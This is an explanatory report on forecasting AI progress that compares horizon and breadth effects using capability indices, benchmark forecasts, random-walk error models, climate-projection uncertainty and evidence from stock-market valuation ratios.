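# Are long-run AI trends easier to forecast than near-term milestones?

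## What is forecast, how far ahead, and how accuracy is scored

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future, specifically enough that events can prove the estimate right or wrong. Some forecasters extrapolate the trend in past test results. Others survey experts, or combine the probabilities that people with good forecasting records assign to specific events. Governments and companies may use any of these methods to decide how early to prepare for a new capability.

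Some forecasters think the general course of AI capability is predictable years ahead, even though nobody can say which achievements will arrive in the coming months. They compare it to the stock market, where price-to-earnings ratios predict returns poorly over the next year but better over the next decade.

The claim that long-run AI trends are easier to forecast than near-term milestones involves two differences: forecast horizon and breadth. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Breadth is whether the forecast concerns an aggregate trend, which is the path over time of a measure that combines many tasks or systems, or a milestone, which is a specified achievement that has either happened or not by a given date. Someone who compares forecasts of "AI in general, ten years from now" with forecasts of "this theorem, next year" can't tell whether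 horizon or breadth explains a difference in accuracy. A commenter on *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the narrower claim that progress is relatively predictable "in terms of amount of progress, not specific capabilities". This concerns only breadth, and could hold at one year as well as at ten.

### Four combinations of horizon and breadth

A forecast of next year's score on an AI index is broad and has a short horizon. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record on release. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 169.95 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.23 to 176.37.

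Forecasting the same index ten years ahead is a broad forecast at a long horizon. Epoch AI's line stops at the start of 2027. Extending it at a constant 14 points a year would put the index near 310 in January 2037. However, the rate was only 6 points a year for the models that preceded "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the line at that rate would give about 230.

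A forecast of next year's score on a named benchmark, or of whether a named theorem will be proved by then, is specific and has a short horizon. Around the end of 2024, respondents to an AI Digest survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the best score by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasts about theorems were less accurate. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. The experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports the 2040 figure as the median of a panel of 339. *An Anthropic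 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

A forecast that a named achievement will happen in ten years is both specific and long-range. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI system "operating independently" will settle such a problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. With 17 forecasters, the median answer was December 2035. The Riemann proof does not obviously meet these terms, because a mathematician worked with Claude and released the proof as computer code. The same proof can therefore resolve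 one milestone question but not a similar one.

A clear outcome requires this kind of wording. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observes that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write. An index of several overlapping questions captures a vague concept such as "general intelligence" better than any single question, but takes more work to run. Specific forecasts can also be judged as a set. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI scientists' survey predictions of 32 milestones and called their overall record "just right". Early and late arrivals can cancel out in an overall verdict like this, so a set of forecasts can be right on the whole even when most of them are wrong.

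### What benchmarks, the ECI and METR task length measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in an agreed way, that researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model's score is the percentage it solves.

Because such a score cannot pass 100%, benchmarks saturate. Once the leading models solve nearly everything, better models no longer score visibly higher. Benchmarks also don't separate models that all score near zero. In the data Epoch AI publishes with its index, the ECI, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o mini both scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although they are 6 points apart on the index. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both scored about zero on FrontierMath, although they are nearly 7 points apart. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to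 three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

Because benchmarks saturate, longer-range forecasts tend to use broader measures. A forecast of the FrontierMath score in 2036 would be of little interest, since the score will probably be close to the maximum. Forecasters who look ten years ahead therefore turn to indices or milestones, so one-year and ten-year forecasts of the same benchmark can rarely be compared directly.

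The ECI is meant to avoid this problem. It combines results from 41 benchmarks of differing difficulty, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. In principle, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step depends on assumptions in the statistical model, much as it does for IQ. What AI can usefully do may therefore not improve at a steady rate even when ECI scores rise in a straight line.

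METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. Its staff time skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, give the same tasks to AI agents, and estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. For GPT-5 the 50% figure was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR calls this the "time horizon", but this report calls it "METR task length" to avoid confusion with the forecast horizon, which is unrelated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure is not the time for which an AI can work unattended, and that it covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that are tidier than most paid work.

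METR task length has no upper limit in principle, but METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that relatively few of those tasks are still too hard for the latest models.

### Ways to score a forecast

Absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, in either direction. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so the absolute error was 20 percentage points. For quantities that grow by doubling, such as METR task length, the ratio of forecast to outcome is more informative, because a two-hour miss is far more serious when the true value is one hour than when it is 100 hours.

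Date error is the gap between the forecast date and the actual date on which a quantity crosses a threshold or an event occurs. In November 2025, the median forecast for the next solution to a Millennium problem by anyone was September 2031, on a Metaculus question listed beside isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). If OpenAI's solution of September 2026 counts, the date error is five years. For a steady trend, date error is roughly the error in level divided by the average growth rate, or drift. A 5-point error on the ECI is therefore a date error of about four months if the index grows 14 points a year, or ten months if it grows 6.

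R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that a predictor accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their average)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses R-squared to test how well one measure of AI capability predicts another. Its combined benchmark score, the basis of the ECI, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR task length across models. Among the individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, and high values are easy to get with so few. Some benchmarks had a negative R-squared, which means that guessing the average for every model would have done better. The same errors give a higher R-squared when the outcomes are more spread out.

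Skill is accuracy relative to a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues":

Skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the simple rule)

A skill of 1 is perfect and a skill of 0 is no better than the rule. Skill can rank forecasts differently from absolute error. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by only 7.1 points (88% against 80.9%), but the best score was already 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, so "no change" would have missed by 9.2 points, which gives a skill of 0.23. The Cybench forecast missed by 20 points, but its skill is higher, at 0.57, because "no change" would have missed by 47. Skill also depends on the starting point. Measured from 55%, the best SWE-bench Verified score before o3, the same forecast has a skill of 0.73.

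The Brier score for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in particular areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to rank forecasters, but they show how much a single confident miss can raise the average.

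Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen, and about nine in ten of their 90% intervals should contain the outcome. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. The experts who gave 10% to a Millennium solution by 2027 score a poor 0.81 on that question, but they could be well calibrated over a hundred others. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting has too few resolved questions to check calibration. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by quoting the historical average every time.

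### How accuracy can fall and rise at once

Whether the distant future is more predictable can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose each technology in a large set has its own performance index. Half the indexes rise 2 points a year on average, half rise 6, and the forecaster knows which is which. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 points after one year and 12 points after ten. The signal-to-noise ratio is the expected change over the forecast horizon divided by the standard deviation of the errors at that horizon.

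| | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, slow and fast group | 2 and 6 points | 20 and 60 points |
| Standard deviation of the error | 4 points | 12 points |
| Date error, fast group | about 8 months | about 2 years |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, fast group | 1.5 | 5 |
| R-squared, all technologies | 20% | 74% |

The R-squared is the variance of the expected gains divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. After one year, the expected gains lie 2 points either side of their average, a variance of 4. The error variance is 16, so the R-squared is 4/20, or 20%. After ten years, the expected gains lie 20 points either side, a variance of 400. The error variance is 144, so the R-squared is 400/544, or 74%. The ten-year forecast is three times worse by absolute error and by date error, but more than three times better by the other two measures.

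The result depends on how fast the errors grow. If they grew in proportion to the horizon, to 40 points after ten years, the signal-to-noise ratio would stay at 1.5 and R-squared at 20%. Long-run forecasts score better on these measures only if errors grow more slowly than the trend.

Epoch AI's projection has this property over a few months. Between 3 September 2026 and 1 January 2027, its 90% interval widens from 8.8 to 10.1 points, while the expected gain since the last record-setting model, in June, grows from 3.3 to 8.0. But the interval assumes that the straight line continues, so it doesn't account for a trend break (a lasting change in the drift), which is the main danger at longer horizons.

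### Which score suits which decision

Someone predicting a level of performance, for example to decide how hard tests for 2028 models must be, needs to know the forecast's absolute error in the test's units or, for METR task length, the ratio between forecast and actual values. They also need an interval with a record of good calibration, since its upper end determines how much room to leave for models that beat the central forecast. R-squared is of little use here because it may be high across many technologies even when the forecast for the one in question is too imprecise to act on.

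Forecasters can predict a measure's level well and still be wrong about when it will reach a given value. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes both kinds of forecast for the highest METR task length at 80% success. In April and May 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among the public. The same groups predicted that the figure would reach 8 hours in 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively. Their forecasts of the level differed by at most half an hour, but their forecasts of the date differed by up to nine years.

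For a forecast date, a planner wants to know how far off it was and in which direction, because a capability that arrives two years early usually does more damage to a plan than one that arrives two years late. For the same reason, the early part of the distribution matters more than the median. The Metaculus forecasters whose median was December 2035 also gave a 26.5% chance that the event would come before 2030, and an office that needs four years to prepare should plan around that 26.5% chance.

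The Brier score is the natural choice for forecasts of yes-or-no events, together with calibration over many questions and skill relative to the historical frequency of similar events. Skill is hard to measure for a milestone with no precedent, because there is no agreed set of similar events for calculating that frequency.

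## How predictability changes with horizon in a simple model

Long-run forecasts can have a better or worse signal-to-noise ratio than short-run ones, depending on where their errors come from. In a random walk with drift, one of the simplest models of a growing quantity, errors come from surprises after the forecast and from a wrong estimate of the trend. The ratio in this model rises with the horizon. If the trend can also speed up or slow down, the ratio eventually falls.

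### A random walk with steady drift

Take the base-2 logarithm of some measure of capability, so that one unit is one doubling and steady percentage growth becomes a straight line. Each year the level y changes by the drift μ plus a random surprise:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is independent from year to year. A good year raises the level permanently, because the next year's growth starts from the new level. In an ordinary straight-line fit, a good year is a temporary departure from a fixed line. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the random walk to model the falling costs of technologies. They derived a formula for the size of its forecast errors and tested it on 53 technologies.

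The derivation has three steps.

1. Over t years, t independent surprises accumulate. Their variances add, which gives σ²t.
2. The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average yearly change over the past m years. This is the latest level minus the level m years ago, divided by m, so the years in between don't affect it. The variance of the estimate is σ²/m.
3. The forecast repeats the mistake in the drift every year. After t years the mistake is t times as large, and its variance is t² times as large, or σ²t²/m.

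Past surprises are independent of future ones, so the two variances add:

error variance = σ² (t + t²/m)

Dividing the expected growth, μt, by the square root of this variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = μt / (σ √(t + t²/m)) = (μ/σ) √(mt / (m + t))

The ratio rises with t because good and bad years partly cancel, while the drift adds up. It levels off at μ√m/σ because, at long horizons, the forecast error caused by an error in the estimated drift grows as fast as the expected growth. When the forecast horizon equals the length of the past data (t = m), the ratio is 71% of this limit.

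### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from AI data. Suppose capability doubles twice a year (μ = 2), the noise is σ = 0.8 doublings, and the forecaster has six years of data (m = 6).

| | 1 year ahead | 4 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | 2 doublings | 8 doublings | 20 doublings |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.9 doublings | 2.1 doublings | 4.1 doublings |
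| The same error as a factor | 1.8 | 4.2 | 17.5 |
| Date error | 0.4 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The ratio doubles between horizons of one and ten years and continues to rise toward a maximum of 6.1. Over the same range, the typical error grows from a factor of 1.8 to 17.5, and the date error grows fivefold.

The main source of error also changes with the horizon. Error in the estimated drift accounts for 14% of the error variance one year ahead and 63% ten years ahead, so a longer record helps long-range forecasts most. With 24 years of data instead of six, the one-year ratio would rise only from 2.3 to 2.4, but the ten-year ratio would rise from 4.8 to 6.6. AI forecasters rarely have records that long, because most benchmarks saturate within a few years.

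Two refinements by Farmer and Lafond make the long-range forecast less precise. First, the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same six years, so a 95% interval should extend about 2.6 standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of the usual 2. At ten years, the forecast becomes roughly 20 doublings plus or minus 11, instead of plus or minus 8. Second, surprises may carry over, with one good year making another more likely, so they cancel out less. With the degree of carry-over that best matched the errors for the technologies they studied, and the same year-to-year variation, the ten-year error in the example would be 31% larger. The ratio would still rise with the horizon, but only to 3.7 at ten years.

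### A definition under which predictability falls

Economists have a measure of predictability that gives the opposite answer for the same random walk. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring predictability*, compare the expected loss from a short-run forecast with the expected loss from a long-run one, where "loss" is whatever penalty the user attaches to an error:

predictability = 1 − (expected loss at the short horizon) / (expected loss at the long horizon)

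If forecasts are scored by squared error and the forecaster knows the drift, the predictability of a random walk j years ahead, relative to k years ahead, is 1 − j/k. Relative to a ten-year forecast, predictability is 90% at one year, 60% at four years and zero at ten. In the worked example, the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and the figures are 96%, 75% and zero.

The drift μ does not appear in this formula, so a technology that doubles twice a year and one that never improves are equally predictable if their noise is the same. The signal-to-noise ratio does include the drift, so it is higher when more growth is expected. Under Diebold and Kilian's definition, predictability cannot rise with the horizon, because the best available forecast doesn't become more accurate in absolute terms as the horizon lengthens. Diebold and Kilian applied their measure to US private investment, after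 allowing for a linear trend, and used a forecast ten years ahead as the benchmark. Predictability was close to 80% one quarter ahead, about 20% a year ahead, and essentially zero beyond two years.

Skill depends in a similar way on the baseline used for comparison. In the worked example, the forecast's skill relative to "no change", using squared errors, rises from 84% at one year to 96% at ten, because "no change" is a very poor forecast for something that doubles twenty times. Its skill relative to "the trend continues" is zero at every horizon, because the two forecasts are identical. A forecaster who beats "no change" over a decade may therefore know only that the quantity is growing.

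### When the drift itself wanders

So far the drift has been constant. Now suppose it changes a little each year, by a random amount with standard deviation ω. A change in the drift affects the level in every later year, so early changes do the most damage. A change of 0.4 doublings a year, one year into a ten-year forecast, shifts the final level by 3.6 doublings. The same change a year before the end shifts it by 0.4. Adding up the variances of all these effects over t years gives an extra term:

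error variance = σ² (t + t²/m) + ω²t³/3

Physicists use the same cubic term for atomic clocks, whose ticking rate can wander. *A mathematical model for the atomic clock error in case of jumps* (Zucca and Tavella, 2015) includes it in the variance of a clock's accumulated time error.

The expected growth squared is proportional to t², but the new term is proportional to t³ and eventually dominates. The ratio therefore rises to a peak and then falls. Its square is

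ratio² = μ² / (σ²/t + σ²/m + ω²t/3)

and this is largest when σ²/t equals ω²t/3, which gives

t = √3 σ/ω

The length of the record, m, affects the height of the peak but not its position. With ω = 0.4 and the other numbers as before, the ratio rises from 2.2 at one year to a peak of 2.9 near 3.5 years, then falls to 2.4 at ten years. It stays within 10% of its maximum from about 1.6 to 7.4 years. The absolute errors are much larger than with a steady drift. At ten years the standard deviation is 8.4 doublings, a factor of more than 300, and the date error is about four years.

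Two horizons have the same ratio if their product is the square of the peak horizon. In this example the square is 12, so a 12-year forecast has the same ratio as a one-year forecast. For a ten-year forecast to have a better ratio than a one-year forecast, ω must be less than about 0.55σ, or 0.44 in the example. Even on its most favourable measure, then, the claim that the long run is easier to forecast depends on how stable the drift is compared with the yearly noise. Six years of data are far too few to measure ω precisely, so the forecaster has to judge it from other technologies or from knowledge of what drives the trend.

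The formula still slightly understates the variance because it assumes that the drift starts to wander only after the forecast. If the drift also wandered during the past six years, the average over those years is a poor estimate of its current value. This adds ω²mt²/3 to the variance and lowers the three ratios to about 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0. A longer record is therefore not always better, because older data reflect an earlier drift. The best length is again √3 σ/ω, or about 3.5 years here.

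Drift may also change in a single jump, called a trend break. Zucca and Tavella include such jumps because satellite clocks sometimes have them. The resulting error is zero until the jump and then grows at a constant rate. If the drift in the example fell from 2 doublings a year to 1 after two years, a forecast for next year would be unaffected, but the ten-year forecast would be 8 doublings too high, about twice the standard deviation that the steady-drift formula gives. This is a practical concern for AI because Ho and colleagues think the trend in model capabilities may already have changed.

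### Breadth

Nothing above depends on whether the forecast is about one task or many. Suppose that n tasks all have the same drift, that the yearly noise on each has a standard deviation of σ, and that the noise on any two tasks has a correlation of ρ. The yearly noise in their average has the variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is zero, averaging 100 tasks cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many tasks the average includes. The remaining variance comes from shared shocks, such as a new training method that improves performance on every task or a chip shortage that delays every new model.

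As another illustration, if each task has a noise of 1.6 doublings and ρ is 0.25, most of the reduction in noise from averaging comes from the first few tasks. An average of ten tasks has a noise of 0.91 doublings. An average of 41 tasks, the number of benchmarks in the ECI, has a noise of 0.83, and no number of tasks would bring it below 0.80.

With a steady drift of 2 doublings a year and six years of data, the signal-to-noise ratios are:

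| | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Average of ten tasks | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The ratio for ten tasks in ten years is about 3.7 times the ratio for one task next year. The longer horizon contributes a factor of 2.1 and the greater breadth a factor of 1.75.

If all tasks share the same wandering drift, averaging across them reduces σ but not ω, so the ratio, which peaks at a horizon of √3 σ/ω, peaks earlier. With ω = 0.4, the peak is at about 7 years for a single task and 4 years for the average of ten. A broad index has a better ratio at every horizon, but it gains less from a longer horizon.

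The difficulty of forecasting a milestone also depends on how close the trend is to the threshold at the deadline, because the outcome is yes or no. Suppose a task is 10 doublings beyond the current level, so the trend should reach it in five years. With the single-task noise and a steady drift, the chance that the level is above the threshold is about 12% after three years, 50% after five and 89% after ten. The question is hardest at five years, when the expected Brier score is 0.25, and easier before and after. A milestone question can therefore be easy at a long horizon because its deadline is well after the trend should reach the threshold. Two forecasters' records are comparable only if their questions were about equally close to the threshold.

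### The same pattern in climate projections

Climate scientists have studied the effects of horizon and breadth more thoroughly than AI forecasters have. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, analysed temperature projections from 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. They divided the uncertainty into three parts. They fitted a smooth curve to each projection and treated departures from it as internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuations. They used differences between models under the same scenario to measure model uncertainty, and differences between the average projections for the three scenarios to measure uncertainty about emissions.

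Internal variability stays about the same size, so it matters less as the expected warming grows. In most regions it makes up 40–60% of the uncertainty for the first decade. Disagreement between models grows with time, though more slowly than the warming, and the choice of emissions scenario becomes important only after several decades. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises and then falls. For ten-year average temperatures, it peaks between about 30 and 80 years ahead, depending on the region.

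These parts correspond only loosely to the terms in the random-walk model. Disagreement between climate models resembles a mistaken estimate of the drift, and uncertainty about emissions resembles a drift that may change. But short-run noise is less of a problem for long-range climate projections than for a random walk, because a warm year does not permanently raise the temperature the way a surprise permanently shifts a random walk.

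Hawkins and Sutton also found that the signal-to-noise ratio tends to peak earlier for larger regions because they have less internal variability, as the formula √3 σ/ω implies. Smaller regions generally have lower ratios, but Africa's is higher than the world's because models disagree less about the tropics and temperatures there fluctuate less. A narrow forecast can therefore be easier than a broad one if its subject is unusually steady.

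The climate ratio measures how far models differ from each other, not how far they are from the actual temperature. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that the relationship between disagreement and error is rarely simple in weather forecasting, and that few researchers had studied it for climate. If all the models shared a mistake, the ratio would look better than it should. Similarly, AI forecasters might all extrapolate the same trend and take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

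Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, checked the method using seven climate models that research centres had each run 16 to 100 times from different starting conditions. This let them measure each model's internal variability directly from the differences between its runs, without fitting a curve. The original method worked well for the whole globe, with a possible bias below 20%, but the bias could reach 50% for smaller areas such as the British Isles. They also found that projections from the newest generation of models often differed more from one another than those from the previous generation. If earlier models were too similar, better science can therefore increase the measured uncertainty.

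### Ceilings, feedback and responses to the forecast

The random-walk model puts no ceiling on capability. In the worked example, capability doubles 20 times in ten years. If it were measured by METR task length, starting at one hour, it would end at about a million hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work for one person. Long before then, the measure would stop working or lose its meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the available tasks take people at most about 30 hours, and that there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to continue the roughly linear pattern. The curve could become unusually flat or steep, and checks that assume a straight line would not detect the change. Sarma and colleagues object more generally that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A wandering drift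 allows for gradual changes of this kind, but only if the forecaster has chosen ω well.

The model also assumes that the drift doesn't depend on the level already reached, but Ho and colleagues warn that AI systems could contribute to AI research and speed up later progress. Suppose that each doubling gained adds 0.1 doublings a year to the drift. Expected growth over the first year would be 2.1 doublings instead of 2, a difference that the yearly noise would hide. Over ten years it would be 34 doublings instead of 20. An unexpected extra doubling today would also grow to 2.7 extra doublings after ten years. Feedback therefore causes the largest errors at long horizons, where the steady-drift model has its best ratio, and the short-horizon results that forecasters can check first are the least likely to reveal it.

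Finally, people may act on the forecast. A prediction of rapid progress could attract investment that speeds AI up, or lead governments to restrict it. Climate scientists deal with this by making a separate projection for each emissions scenario. Lehner and colleagues stress that these scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the average of them is no more likely than any one scenario. AI forecasters could make one forecast for continued growth in computing power and another for a limit on it, though they could check only the forecast whose condition came true. They would probably need to separate the cases much sooner than climate scientists do. In Hawkins and Sutton's projections, which began in 2000, the emissions scenarios gave nearly identical temperatures until about 2025 because the climate responds slowly, but a decision to halt the training of large models could change the AI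 trend within a year.

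## What stock-market valuations show about long horizons

The best-known evidence that something can be easier to forecast ten years ahead than one year ahead comes from share prices. Researchers divide the price of a share index by a measure of what its companies earn or pay out, and test how well this ratio predicts later prices. They forecast the same broad index at one year and at ten, so any difference in accuracy reflects the forecast horizon rather than the breadth of what is forecast.

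### Why a stable ratio must predict something

The price-earnings ratio is the price of a share divided by the past year's earnings per share. Earnings collapse in recessions, which can make the ratio jump even when shares are cheap. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) avoids this by using average earnings over the past ten years, corrected for inflation. The dividend-price ratio is the past year's dividends divided by the price, so it is low when shares are expensive.

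Suppose the CAPE is 40 and its historical average is 16. For it to return to 16, prices must fall by 60%, smoothed earnings must grow to two and a half times their present level, or prices must fall and earnings grow by smaller amounts. *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (Campbell and Shiller, 2001) starts from this arithmetic. If a ratio stays within its historical range, an extreme value must predict a change in prices or in fundamentals (earnings or dividends). If price changes are unpredictable, as the random-walk theory of share prices holds, a low dividend-price ratio must be followed by unusually fast dividend growth.

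They tested this on US data from 1872. The dividend-price ratio averaged 4.65% and crossed that average 29 times, at intervals of one to twenty years. Between any given year and the next crossing, the initial ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in price growth but only 0.25% of the variation in dividend growth. Prices did almost all the adjusting. A forecaster can't use the 63%, however, because nobody knows in advance when the next crossing will come. At fixed horizons the R-squared values are much lower:

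| Predictor and outcome, after inflation | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio, price growth | under 1% | 9% |
| Dividend-price ratio, dividend growth | 13% | 1% |
| CAPE, growth in smoothed earnings | 1% | 5% |

The CAPE did better on prices, accounting for 30% of the variation in ten-year price growth. It also accounted for 40% of the variation in ten-year returns, which include dividends, compared with 16% for the dividend-price ratio.

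An R-squared of 40% still leaves a typical error 77% as large as that of guessing the historical average every time. The error in the level also grows with the horizon. In *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, Cochrane (2007) estimated that surprises in annual returns had a standard deviation of about 20% between 1927 and 2004. If yearly surprises are independent, their total over ten years has a standard deviation of about 62%, which an R-squared of 40% reduces to 48%. A one-year forecast is then typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 and a ten-year forecast by a factor of 1.6. The ten-year forecast is better only when judged by R-squared or by the average annual return, for which the error falls from 20 percentage points to about 5.

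### The warning of December 1996

On 3 December 1996, Campbell and Shiller told the US Federal Reserve Board that share valuations implied a poor long-run outlook. They published the argument in a 1998 article. According to Estrada's *Multiples for Valuation* (2026), they predicted in it that share prices would fall by 40% after inflation over ten years.

At first the market rose instead of falling, and by early 2001 real prices were 80% higher than at the time of the testimony. The CAPE had reached 44.9 in January 2000, far above the previous record of 28.0, set in 1929. Campbell and Shiller repeated their warning. Their regression on the dividend-price ratio implied a real loss of 55% over the ten years from 2000. The regression on the CAPE implied an even larger fall, which they did not find credible because the ratio was so far outside its historical range.

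Real share prices rose by about 50% in the decade after 1996, although the forecast made that year was for a 40% fall. The S&P 500 index rose from about 741 at the end of 1996 to 1,418 at the end of 2006, while consumer prices rose by about 27%. Share prices did fall heavily after the 1998 article, which Estrada calls prescient, but that is generous given how the 1996 forecast turned out. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, say that the very low returns predicted in the late 1990s did not arrive until the early 2000s.

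The same approach gave a fairly good ten-year forecast when started three years later, at the end of 1999. By the end of 2009 the index had fallen from 1,469 to 1,115, a real loss of about 41%. The forecast from 1996 had the wrong sign because the ratio, though already high, kept rising for another three years, and the later fall did not undo the whole rise by 2006.

### How chance can produce the same pattern

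The main statistical objection is that R-squared would rise with the horizon even if valuations predicted nothing. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, consider regressions of this form at several horizons:

return over J years = a + b × (valuation ratio today) + error

Suppose the true value of b is zero at every horizon. In any finite set of data, the estimated b will differ from zero by chance. The chance errors at different horizons are almost the same error repeated, so a consistent pattern across horizons is weaker evidence of predictability than it would be if the errors were independent.

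The reason is that valuation ratios change slowly. In their data, the correlation between the dividend-price ratio in one year and the next is about 0.953. Suppose a year with a very high return happens to follow a high ratio. The ratio was probably high in the preceding four years too. If the researcher calculates a five-year return from every starting year, five of those returns include the lucky year and all five started from a high ratio, so that year counts about five times. With no true predictability, the one-year estimate of b has a correlation of 98.8% with the two-year estimate, 94.5% with the five-year estimate, and over 87% with the ten-year estimate.

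The effect on R-squared follows in three steps, where ρ is the autocorrelation.

1. If the one-year estimate of b is wrong by some amount, the expected error in the J-year estimate is S times as large, where S = 1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(J−1). For ρ = 0.953 and J = 5, S is 4.55.
2. The variation that the regression appears to explain is proportional to the square of the estimate, so it becomes 4.55², or 20.7, times as large.
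3. The variance of the returns themselves is only five times as large, because five independent years add up.

Dividing the second result by the third gives the growth in R-squared:

R²(J years) = R²(one year) × S² / J

At five years the multiplier is 20.7/5, or 4.14, so an R-squared of 3% that arises by chance at one year becomes about 12%. At ten years the multiplier is 6.6, and the same 3% becomes about 20%. The multiplier is smaller for a ratio that changes faster. Campbell and Shiller estimated an autocorrelation of 0.81 for the dividend-price ratio between 1872 and 1997, which gives a multiplier of 2.4 at five years.

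Boudoukh and colleagues checked the result by generating 100,000 artificial 75-year histories in which returns were unpredictable. In 66% of them, the estimates of b rose or fell steadily from the one-year to the five-year horizon. Five independent estimates would do so less than 2% of the time. Among histories with a one-year R-squared above 0.5%, the five-year R-squared was on average 4.6 times the one-year figure. In the actual data for 1926–2004, R-squared rose from 5.16% at one year to 20.76% at five years, a factor of 4.0. The increase therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence from one-year returns, which few researchers found impressive.

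Valuations may still be useful, because a real signal that builds up over time also makes R-squared rise, as in the earlier example of slow and fast technologies. Since R-squared would rise under either explanation, the rise doesn't show which one is correct.

### How few decades the data contain

Long records also contain fewer independent observations of long-horizon returns than they seem to. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, warn that overlapping returns add very little information. In their main example, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Problems with a Long Horizon Predictability*, fifty years of data contain ten separate five-year periods. Starting a new five-year period every month gives about 600 observations, but together they hold only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

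They apply the same reasoning to a passage in which Shiller counts 17 new ten-year returns, with starting years from 1987 to 2003. Two ten-year returns that start a year apart share nine years, so their correlation is about 0.9 even if yearly returns are independent. By their count, the 17 new returns added only two separate decades. The whole record from 1883 had 12, with a correlation of 0.38 between the inverse of the CAPE and the following ten-year return. Removing the most unusual decade reduced the correlation to 0.28.

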